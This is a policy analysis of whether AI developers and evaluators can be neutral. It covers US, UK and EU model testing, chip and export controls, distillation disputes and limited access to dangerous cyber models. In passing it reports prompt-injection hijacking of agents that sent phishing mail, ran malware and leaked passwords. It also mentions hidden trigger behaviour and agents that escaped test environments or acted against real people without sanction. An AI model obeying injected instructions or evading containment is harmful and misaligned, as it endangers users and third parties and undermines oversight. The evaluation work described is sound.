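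The law also limits what Larkfield can do. US export rules generally don't cover published research, but private technical help to a blacklisted company such as Z.ai might need a licence. An agreement among rivals to delay their releases might look like a cartel under competition law. Since 2021, China has required companies to report security flaws in their products to the government within two days, so a confidential warning to a Chinese developer may not stay confidential.

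Most of what Larkfield could safely share doesn't depend on neutrality. It could publish its testing procedure and still keep its intelligence contract. A Chinese engineer can check a verification method by reading it, no matter who sent it. Neutrality matters more for warnings, which she would have to take on trust.

### How to find out whether neutral developers cooperate more

No frontier developer is fully neutral at present, so neutral developers can't be compared with geopolitically aligned ones. Comparing companies by their degree of neutrality would also be misleading, because the largest developers have both the most safety research to share and the closest ties to governments. A simple count of shared research might therefore make geopolitical alignment seem to increase sharing when the real cause was company size.

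A better test would follow the same company over time. If a developer took on military work, researchers could count the warnings and unpublished safety findings it gave foreign rivals in the year before and the year after. A sharp fall would suggest that geopolitical alignment hinders safety cooperation, especially if there was no fall at similar companies whose military work had not changed. The researchers would need access to confidential records, since the most useful warnings are often private.

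They would also need to know whether rivals believed the warnings. Suppose a Swiss university and Larkfield each reported 20 comparable flaws to the same Chinese developers. If the developers usually fixed flaws within ten days when the university reported them but took a month when Larkfield did, they would probably trust Larkfield somewhat less because of its ties to its government. If they took equally long in both cases, neutrality would be worth much less than its supporters hope.

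Under the racing model, a developer with low enmity should finish its safety testing even when a foreign competitor is about to release a better AI system. That situation is a harder test of neutrality. If companies that call themselves neutral shorten their testing as much as everyone else, commercial rivalry is the main reason, and staying out of politics won't prevent it.

If an American laboratory that works for the Pentagon sent a serious warning through the alert channel between Washington and Beijing, and Chinese developers changed their models as a result, that would be strong evidence that rivals can cooperate on safety without neutral companies.

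## Who trusts whose tests

A bank thinking of buying a foreign model, or a government that has just received a warning about one, would like someone other than the developer to have tested it. People abroad will believe the result only if certain conditions hold, and a developer's alignment with one country can undermine each of them.

To find out what a model could do for a determined attacker, a tester usually needs access to it with the filters off. The public version only shows how the model behaves with them on. Only the developer can provide unfiltered access, unless it has published the weights. A developer aligned with its own government will probably give that government access first and never give it to a rival government.

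Other people also need to be able to repeat the test, which is hard because testers keep some questions unpublished so that they don't end up in training data. An official in Beijing has little reason to trust a secret test from Washington.

The tester must be free to publish unfavorable results, including ones that embarrass its own government. It should also have no stake in what the tests find. A state institute with orders to promote the nation's AI industry has such a stake, even if no company pays it.

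### American tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the American standards agency. Under President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, it must evaluate Chinese models and publish the results. Its first such report, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

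The testers also tried to hijack AI agents that could use tools such as email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

The same list included the political finding that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the exercise as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

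The main weakness of CAISI's DeepSeek report is that it combines security tests with a political one. Anyone can download the model and check whether it can be hijacked, but the political test requires somebody to decide which statements are misleading. CAISI also looked only for the Chinese government's narratives, so an American model that repeated misleading claims from Washington would not have scored any worse. A newspaper in Taipei may reasonably want to know the political result, but presenting it alongside the security results gives a Chinese reader an easy excuse to dismiss both.

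CAISI tested a later model, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, and measured the share of party talking points that its answers agreed with. The share was about 26 per cent in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI called this censorship, although agreeing with a claim is different from refusing to discuss it. The differences between languages are still useful to a buyer.

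The main 2026 evaluations contained no political test. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own figures implied about two. CAISI's method assumes that a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), and finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. It then converts capability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that DeepSeek had an even chance of solving.

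Most of that difference came from three of the nine benchmarks, two of which are not public. DeepSeek was 33 to 39 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on those three, but within 7 points on the other six, all of which are public. DeepSeek may have done well on the public questions because it had seen some of them in training. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before it saw any results. But DeepSeek cannot rerun the two non-public tests to check whether they were fair.

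CAISI's staff seem to report results their minister might not like. They found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, after finding the opposite about DeepSeek's prices in 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the Chinese model probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release, and none of the 31 public hijacking attacks the staff tried worked on it. For the mathematics tests, they used a prompt that Z.ai supplied, without which the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. They also reported that GLM-5.2 never refused to help on ten tasks that involved building working cyberattacks.

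When testers assess a rival country's models, other countries should give favourable results more weight than unfavourable ones. To take an invented example, suppose a Brazilian ministry thinks a Chinese model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and that an American tester would fail 90 per cent of unsafe Chinese models and, because of political pressure, 40 per cent of safe ones. If the model fails, the ministry should put the chance that it is unsafe at 69 per cent. If it passes, the ministry should put the chance that it is safe at 86 per cent. Both figures would be 90 per cent if the tester misjudged only 10 per cent of safe models and 10 per cent of unsafe ones. A biased tester can therefore still be informative, especially when its findings are unwelcome to its own government.

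#### A joint test with Britain

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests. In the first, the model had to exploit 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It scored 32 per cent and never took full control of the target, while the best American models took full control on 20 of the 41 on average. In the second, it had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack once in ten attempts.

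The testers acknowledged that the network had no defenders and that Kimi K3's overall cyber score rested on a single benchmark. But Shen (2026) pointed out in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the American models, which averaged 76.2 per cent on the first test, were unnamed. The testers had also switched off those models' outer safeguards. This is the right way to measure capability, but it means that Moonshot could repeat only the tests of its own model. Britain's participation helps a little, though Beijing is unlikely to regard a close American ally as independent.

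Access is also very unequal. CAISI downloaded the DeepSeek and Z.ai weights and ran them on its own servers without asking anyone, but a Chinese institute can't do this with Claude or GPT. Chinese developers tend to publish their weights, which makes their models much easier for foreigners to examine, whatever the developers' ties to the state.

Some American politicians doubt that tests could settle the matter. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. That is true, and equally true of an American model in a French ministry, because any model could behave normally until a rare trigger makes it misbehave.

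A Center for a New American Security report proposed faster tests, with the US publishing a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese release. Huxiu published a Chinese translation, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). The Chinese editors called the report a product of adversarial thinking and told readers not to take it as objective fact. A three-day deadline would strengthen their complaint, because the Kimi K3 assessment took a week and was still preliminary.

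### A referee with a national mission

CAISI has since become CAISSI. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the center's duties include assessing "adversary" systems, guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation and helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. These aims are ordinary for a national agency, but they disqualify it as a neutral evaluator.

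The centre's freedom to publish has also shrunk. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report in June that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments appeared the following month. Both models are Chinese, so if the June report was right, foreign readers could still learn from the centre about the weaknesses of Chinese models but not of American ones.

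By November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and former officials said the administration had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House. Being closer to the president won't make the centre's results more believable to the French or Chinese governments, though it may bring the centre money and influence, as some people hope.

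The centre has made some information public. On 24 November it asked for comments on a draft method for measuring how much AI adds to what people can do, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) explains. Outsiders can check the method, but they can't learn from it how any particular American model performed. The administration has also refused to release key documents about its voluntary pre-release reviews, despite an earlier agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

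### Ten members, and China outside

Governments have tried to pool their testing. The US founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China has never been a member.

In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the mandate also changed, and Britain took over as coordinator. A narrower focus on measurement might make the network easier for a rival to work with, since governments can agree on how to count successful attacks without agreeing on what to do about them. But NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,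 Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes American participation as a way to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and the Chinese government would presumably see itself as one of the targets.

The network's members have run three joint tests. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second, which examined whether models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The same three countries led the third, on agents. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the same department, lists its subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The published lists of participants in these two tests do not include the US, so the network can do some useful work without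 the US, its founder. However, the tests were mainly about improving methods, and they gave no member a right to examine a particular company's next model.

Membership in the network does not guarantee access to a model, as the case of Claude Mythos showed. UK AISI tested Mythos Preview after Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. CAISI ran the same model with its outer safeguards off. The EU, also a member, was still negotiating for access at the start of July. Anthropic and the US government, not the network, decided who could test the model.

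Testing can itself be risky, which is a reasonable argument for keeping the number of testers small. During one of its own cyber evaluations, UK AISI discovered that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. To its credit, the institute disclosed this itself, but a developer could cite the incident when refusing a less experienced foreign tester.

### Evaluators inside the companies

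Private evaluators have no diplomatic interests, but they usually work at the developer's invitation. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims still depend on tests that companies run themselves or on assessors they choose. It proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators.

Late in 2026 the two leading American developers gave some evaluators much closer access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope.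 They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

METR's position at Anthropic therefore looks somewhat stronger, although much depends on how the companies interpret "narrow" and "confidential". Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners answer to a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it.

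Three of the four organisations are American, and Apollo Research started in London. None comes from China or any other country that has long been subject to American export restrictions. A foreign government could hardly call them its representatives. Nationality is also a practical obstacle, because another export order like the one in June 2026 could bar a British assessor from working at OpenAI while allowing her American colleague to continue.

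Commercial ties can matter as much as national ones. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, has invested in one of OpenAI's assessors, Goodfire, which sells tools for examining how models work.

### Europe's power to look

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act without an invitation from their developers. It can also restrict the models' sale in Europe and fine the developers, as The Next Web explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can demand documents first and, if they aren't enough, access to the model itself. It can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

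On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had already asked them how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026). Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission can examine a model on sale in Europe but not necessarily the more dangerous one still in the laboratory.

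The Commission has a stake in the outcome because it wants European companies to replace some American ones. But the Act applies to anyone who sells in the EU, including Mistral and Alibaba. A good test of the Commission's impartiality will be whether it investigates Mistral as readily after a similar incident.

US export rules could also conflict with the European Commission's demands. If the Commission demanded access to a model's weights and the US required an export licence to share them, the developer would have to break one side's rules or withdraw from Europe.

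### Do models vote like their home governments?

Political tests of Chinese models are based on the assumption that a model's outlook is related to where it comes from. Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, used United Nations votes to check this. He gave four models the full text of 5,555 contested resolutions that the General Assembly adopted between 1946 and 2025. Each model had to say whether it would support, oppose or abstain on each resolution, judging only the substance and not representing any country.

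Simple agreement is a poor measure here, because a model that supports every resolution will resemble every country that usually votes yes. Chupilkin therefore also used a method that political scientists developed for governments. It gives each voter a position, θ, and each resolution a number, β, for how sharply and in which direction it divides voters. A voter is more likely to support a resolution when β × θ plus random noise is higher. Resolutions that divide voters sharply count for more in estimating how close voters are to each other.

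| Model | Resolutions supported | Closest permanent Security Council member, 2001–2025 | Distance from that member | Distance from the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | Russia | 0.25 | 2.41 |
| Gemini | 88.5% | Russia | 0.14 | 2.27 |
| Claude Sonnet | 77.8% | Russia | 0.18 | 2.01 |
| DeepSeek | 37.8% | France | 0.41 | 1.46 |

All four models were farthest from the US, though DeepSeek, the Chinese model, was the closest to it of the four. On the 2,104 resolutions that the US opposed and both China and Russia (or the Soviet Union) supported, GPT-5 voted yes 96.1 per cent of the time and DeepSeek 36.1 per cent. By simple agreement, DeepSeek resembled China less than any other permanent member.

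These results don't show that GPT-5 sympathises with Russia. Many of the resolutions combine a principle that few people oppose, such as a right to food, with disputed clauses about trade or finance. The US tends to vote on the whole resolution, while a model may be reacting mostly to the principle. The sample also contains only resolutions that passed, and Chupilkin asked each question once, in English. Still, the study is good evidence that nobody can infer a model's general outlook from its owner's nationality.

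It doesn't contradict the Kimi result either. A developer's home state can shape a model's answers on a few sensitive subjects, mainly in one language, without moving its answers on rural poverty or outer space toward that state's position. CAISI could make its political test fairer by adding misleading claims from several governments, including its own, and asking every model about all of them in several languages.

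### A Swiss or Singaporean verifier

If the American and Chinese institutes both have a stake, a tester from a country with less at stake is an obvious alternative. Digital Watch's *How Switzerland can shape AI in 2026* reports Jovan Kurbalija's suggestion that Switzerland might define trustworthy AI and perhaps certify systems as an international verifier, though this is so far only an idea.

GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) gives some sense of what Switzerland could offer. It reports on a consultation before the 2027 Geneva summit, with a roundtable and 52 substantive written submissions. Neutrality was among the strengths respondents mentioned most often. Some preferred the term "structural credibility", which a country earns through institutions such as its financial regulator. That preference makes sense, because foreigners would trust a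 Swiss tester more for its record than for its nationality. Switzerland has little record in testing frontier models. Respondents also noted that it lacks computing certified for private or regulated work, which a verifier would need to run open-weight models securely.

Singapore has more relevant experience, since it helped lead two of the network's joint tests, and both US and Chinese companies work there. But it gained that experience in a network without China, so it might have to show Beijing that it could act separately from the network.

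Neither country could compel an American or Chinese developer to take part. A Swiss team halfway through testing Claude Fable 5 would have lost access on 12 June 2026 like everyone else. To test reliably, it would need a standing exemption from American export orders. It would also need a concession from China, because Moonshot would probably have to tell the Chinese government about any flaw the Swiss team reported.

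A neutral country might achieve more by hosting tests than by judging the results. An American and a Chinese team could meet in Geneva, each supply half of the secret tasks, watch every run together and publish one set of scores. Because each team would have a strong motive to catch the other cheating, the arrangement would need no disinterested experts, only a laboratory that both governments would accept. It would also fit the exchange of testing practices that US officials have discussed with China.

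### Must the developer be neutral too?

For many purposes, a neutral tester is enough, even if the developer isn't neutral. A driver can believe a crash test without liking the car company's politics. If Larkfield, the invented Seattle developer, gave the Geneva teams full access, a Chinese official could believe the scores even though Larkfield also works for American intelligence. A neutral developer that allowed only American government testers would be less convincing.

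But a test describes one version of a model on one day. A customer who downloads the weights can compare the file's digital fingerprint with that of the file the testers examined, and the file won't change afterwards unless the customer changes it. Customers of Larkfield's online service can't make that comparison, and Larkfield could replace the model the next morning, on its own initiative or on Washington's orders. Frequent retesting would only shorten the time before anyone noticed.

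Hidden behaviour is harder still to test for, since a clean result shows only that the testers didn't find a trigger. A foreign ministry that fears sabotage in a future war would therefore have to judge the developer as well as the test, including what the developer's home government could make it do.

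## What neutrality would do to the spread of dangerous capabilities

Even when testers agree that a model is dangerous, its developer has to decide who may use it. Suppose Larkfield, the invented Seattle developer, builds a model that excels at breaking into computer networks. If it sells to everyone on equal terms, it will probably sell to someone who uses the model to attack hospitals. If it sells only to America's friends, the buyers it turns away may go to a rival that screens customers less carefully, and Larkfield will no longer see what they are doing.

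Whether serving or refusing those buyers is worse depends on how many would switch to a weaker model. Suppose Larkfield has 100 doubtful customers. Each has a 2 per cent chance of doing serious harm with Larkfield's model, since the company catches most misuse. The chance is 3 per cent if they run a weaker model unmonitored on their own machines. Serving all 100 leads to two serious incidents on average. Refusing them leads to 1.5 if half switch and 2.4 if four-fifths do, so refusing causes more incidents than serving once more than two-thirds switch. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

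### How capabilities spread

| Route | What the recipient gets | What slows it | Can a developer slow it by choosing its customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid access | Answers, for as long as the account stays open | Identity checks, monitoring, closing accounts | Yes, if buyers can't easily hide who they are |
| Distillation | Some of the model's skills, permanently, in a model of the recipient's own | Limits on bulk use, detection of suspicious accounts | Only a little, since distillers can buy through other people |
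| Open weights | The whole model, permanently | Not publishing the weights | No |

Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers, for example, stops a company in Shanghai from opening an account in its own name, but it can buy access from a middleman. A distiller that wanted 10 million answers could spread its questions over 2,000 accounts. Each account would send about 30 questions a day for less than six months, which looks like ordinary use.

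Open-weight models are the hardest to control. As Anthropic points out, anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. If a Chinese developer publishes a model that is good at hacking, Larkfield's sales policy does not affect who gets it.

Chip controls work at an earlier stage, by making it harder for a rival to build its own model. They don't stop anyone from using an American one. A developer can lobby for these controls, as Anthropic does, but only a government can impose them.

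### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, US chip rules had a large gap. In May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that the licence requirement depends on where a buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needs a licence too. But a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to the same Chinese company over the internet. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way in South-East Asia.

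A rule that took effect on 19 November targets this practice. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows a data centre will use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An operator can't stay below it by dividing the work between linked sites. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

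The rule also abolished a separate export classification for model weights, which the Biden administration had created and the Trump administration never enforced. The United States has tightened controls on the hardware used to train models while dropping a control designed for the models.

Chinese developers expect the new rule to slow their releases. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company usually leaves six months between major releases, but that this could grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Z.ai had hoped to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, by the end of 2026, but the rule could delay it until 2027. These are forecasts from unnamed people, reported in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) a week after the rule took effect. There is also some evidence from the market.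 The price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips fell by 7 per cent between the end of October and 24 November, and Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. A general fall in AI shares that autumn may also have contributed to the lower price.

Doubling the time between Moonshot's releases would less than double its average lag behind the frontier. Suppose each of its models comes out three months behind the frontier, and the frontier advances steadily. With a release every six months, the lag grows from three months to nine between releases and averages six. With a release every year, it grows from three months to 15 and averages nine. Other Chinese developers would fill part of the gap with their own releases. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

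Chinese developers also have ways to adapt. For GLM-5.4, which came out on 23 November, Z.ai started from an existing 750-billion-parameter model instead of training a bigger one. By the company's account, changes to the design let it match models three or four times as large. Some developers, such as Meituan, can train on Chinese chips, though Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to one forecast that Anthropic cites. The US has also loosened some export controls while tightening others. In January, according to Baker McKenzie, it began to consider applications for licences to sell chips such as the H200 to China case by case, rather than presuming it would refuse them.

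### Six companies accused of copying

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that the six have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It describes distillation as the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

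The agencies also say the companies got around regional bans by using a grey market of middlemen, known as "transfer stations", and services that resell access to many models and hide the customer's details. The companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

Some of the details are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. The mistake doesn't make the whole accusation false, but it is a good reason to ask for the underlying records. The agencies also say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about a month in total when Moonshot released the full Kimi K3 system on 27 July. If the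 agencies are right, either distillation works very quickly or Moonshot used Fable 5 mainly to improve a nearly finished model.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. It described distillation as a common and neutral technique, said American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models too, and threatened countermeasures if the US punished Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) reports that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said she had not read the specific reports but credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation.

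Chinese officials had been a little more flexible in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation but said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, a US official told Reuters. They made no firm commitments.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. The same official said Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents on the subject, and AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes several of the experiments. In one, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages to train one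 of Alibaba's Qwen models. They warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work.

The best evidence for Washington's view is the delay to GLM-5.5, which one person attributed partly to better safeguards against distillation. If distillation hardly mattered, blocking it would not have delayed a flagship model. But the Shanghai researchers started with a strong 72-billion-parameter Chinese model, which a few thousand answers from American models could not have produced. Distillation probably helps a capable developer keep up, but would do much less for one without good engineers and chips.

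Larkfield could fight distillation without favouring any state by forbidding every customer to copy its model and checking every account for the same suspicious patterns. This could still harm innocent customers. If Larkfield followed the three agencies' advice to American developers to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, a bank in Jakarta that suddenly sent it a million questions might receive slightly worse answers without knowing why.

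### Customers who went elsewhere

Restrictions can also encourage people to use other suppliers. A June 2026 US order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that the restrictions helped AI development elsewhere, particularly in Asia. Chinese models were unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon, but they could reportedly do most of what Fable 5 did, so customers had an alternative that US controls could not reach. More than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts signed a letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions.

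Chinese open-weight models are certainly popular abroad:

- Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads over a year on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).
- People downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models over 3 billion times in six months, compared with 418 million downloads for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's, as Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, reports.
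- South Korean developers based 49.3 per cent of the models they published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026 on Chinese ones, and 35.9 per cent on American ones. In 2023 the Chinese share was 1.2 per cent, according to Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*.
- On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese models handled 119.1 trillion tokens in the week to 15 November and had been in first place for 29 weeks, according to 人民日报's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), an article in the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper.

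Chinese state media reported most of these figures, although much of the data is from Hugging Face or a South Korean think tank. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one company's computers may download the same model thousands of times. Nobody downloads Claude or GPT-6, so download comparisons leave out the American models that earn the most money.

The dates also make it unlikely that the June order caused the shift. Chinese models took the lead on OpenRouter in late April, about six weeks before the order, and the South Korean share had already reached 22 per cent in 2025. Price is a better explanation. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn survey, lists GLM-5.2 at $4.40 per million output tokens and Fable 5 at $50. GLM-5.2 also beat Fable 5 in one test of web page design. The order may have sped up a change already under way,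 but lifting it would not have brought back customers who had left to save money.

How far these models trail the frontier depends on the task. In Hugging Face's survey, the best open models reached similar scores two to five months after closed ones, which fits Raschka's estimate of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The gap was wider for dangerous skills, at least in July, when Kimi K3 did less than half as well as the best American models in the joint British and American test of exploiting browser flaws. Switching to a Chinese model would therefore set back an attacker trying to break into a browser much more than a customer who wants a web page, who would lose very little. This makes restrictions more sensible for hacking tools than for ordinary chatbots.

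### Mythos for a chosen few

Anthropic took a middle course with Mythos by giving it only to its partners in Project Glasswing, so that the people who maintain important software could find flaws before attackers did. The planned expansion covered more than 15 countries.

According to Anthropic, access to Mythos helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in April than in all of 2025. Firefox users in Tehran and Shanghai could install the same fixes. A developer can therefore limit who uses a model and still spread much of the benefit regardless of nationality. This works only for software that everyone shares, because a partner that used Mythos to repair its own private network protected only that network.

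How Anthropic chose the members is less clear. The German Marshall Fund describes them as trusted technology and cybersecurity companies and US government agencies, and says Anthropic works with organisations responsible for infrastructure that billions of people depend on. A power company in Nairobi could not tell from that description whether it qualified, or how to appeal if Anthropic refused.

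Glasswing's membership has depended on the US government's approval as well as on how important an organisation's software is. In early June the EU negotiated an agreement to let ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, use Mythos 5, but the export order followed, and Axios reported that the EU was still waiting for access in July.

Not every user of Mythos was purely a defender, given the NSA's reported work on Chinese networks. A Chinese hospital that runs the same software as a German one needs protection just as much, but it would have little reason to see Glasswing as an impartial defence project.

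The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have proposed sharing these decisions with allies. At a G7 summit in France in June, they called for a US-led coalition that would set binding rules, including on access to advanced models, and keep chips from adversaries. This would give Paris and Tokyo some influence over the list, but the list still wouldn't be neutral and would probably exclude the Chinese hospital.

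### The same conditions for every buyer

A developer could instead be neutral between states but strict about uses. For its most dangerous capabilities, Larkfield might require every buyer to:

- prove who it is and who will actually use the model
- promise not to attack civilians, develop weapons of mass destruction or pass the capability on, including by distillation
- use the model only on servers that Larkfield controls
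- let an independent inspector read records of how it used the model
- accept that Larkfield will end the service if the inspector finds a serious breach

A German hospital network looking for flaws in its own systems could easily meet these conditions. So could a Chinese power company doing the same, if both governments allowed the sale.

A military buyer is a much harder case. The conditions don't forbid military work as such, and the US Navy could use the model to protect its payroll system. But if the Navy wanted to use it on a classified network to plan attacks, Larkfield, like Anthropic, couldn't check what happened there. No navy would show its list of targets to a foreign inspector. If Larkfield accepted an American inspector with a security clearance, it would have to accept a Chinese one for the Chinese navy, and neither would be independent of the buyer.

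Larkfield could drop inspection and rely on promises, but it would have to accept the same promises from both navies. Export law would almost certainly stop it from serving the Chinese one, so a rule that looked neutral would in practice arm only the United States. To be consistent, Larkfield would have to refuse both navies the dangerous capabilities unless they accept inspection. It would then be in a dispute with the Pentagon much like Anthropic's, made harder because it was treating the US Navy and its main rival alike.

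A foreign ministry might refuse to let anyone see its records because it thinks inspectors are spies. Larkfield should refuse it these capabilities but could still sell it an ordinary model. The ministry might then download a Chinese model, which Larkfield's conditions wouldn't cover. The rule can't solve the original dilemma, but the ministry could change the answer by accepting inspection next year, whereas a company that Larkfield excluded for being Chinese could do nothing about it.

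Critics could call the rule disguised national alignment, since secretive governments would fail it more often than open ones. The complaint would be fair if Larkfield waived inspection for American agencies. If it held them to the same rule, the unequal results would come from how the buyers behaved.

Anthropic would object instead that a Chinese company might sincerely accept every condition and later receive a secret order from its government to break them. Running the model only on Larkfield's servers reduces this danger, because Larkfield can end the service and the buyer keeps no copy. The buyer would still keep whatever it had already learned, and someone could do a lot of damage in a week with a list of flaws in a foreign power grid. For capabilities that dangerous, Larkfield might reasonably limit every buyer to testing systems it can prove it owns.

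### Safety or only time?

Suppose Larkfield gives its model only to defenders, and attackers can download an equally good one 93 days later. The defenders benefit only if they repair their systems within those 93 days. If a software company takes 30 days to find and fix a flaw and a bank takes 45 more to install the fix, the bank is protected 18 days before attackers get their model. A hospital whose scanners need the manufacturer's approval might take 200 days, so restricting the model would only delay the attack.

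Researchers could measure whether selective access does more than delay harm.

| What to measure | Evidence that it buys safety | Evidence that it buys only time |
|---|---|---|
| How soon anyone can download a model that is as good at hacking | The delay is longer than most repairs take | The delay is shorter than most repairs take |
| What refused customers do | They go without, or use something much weaker | They switch to a similar model that nobody monitors |
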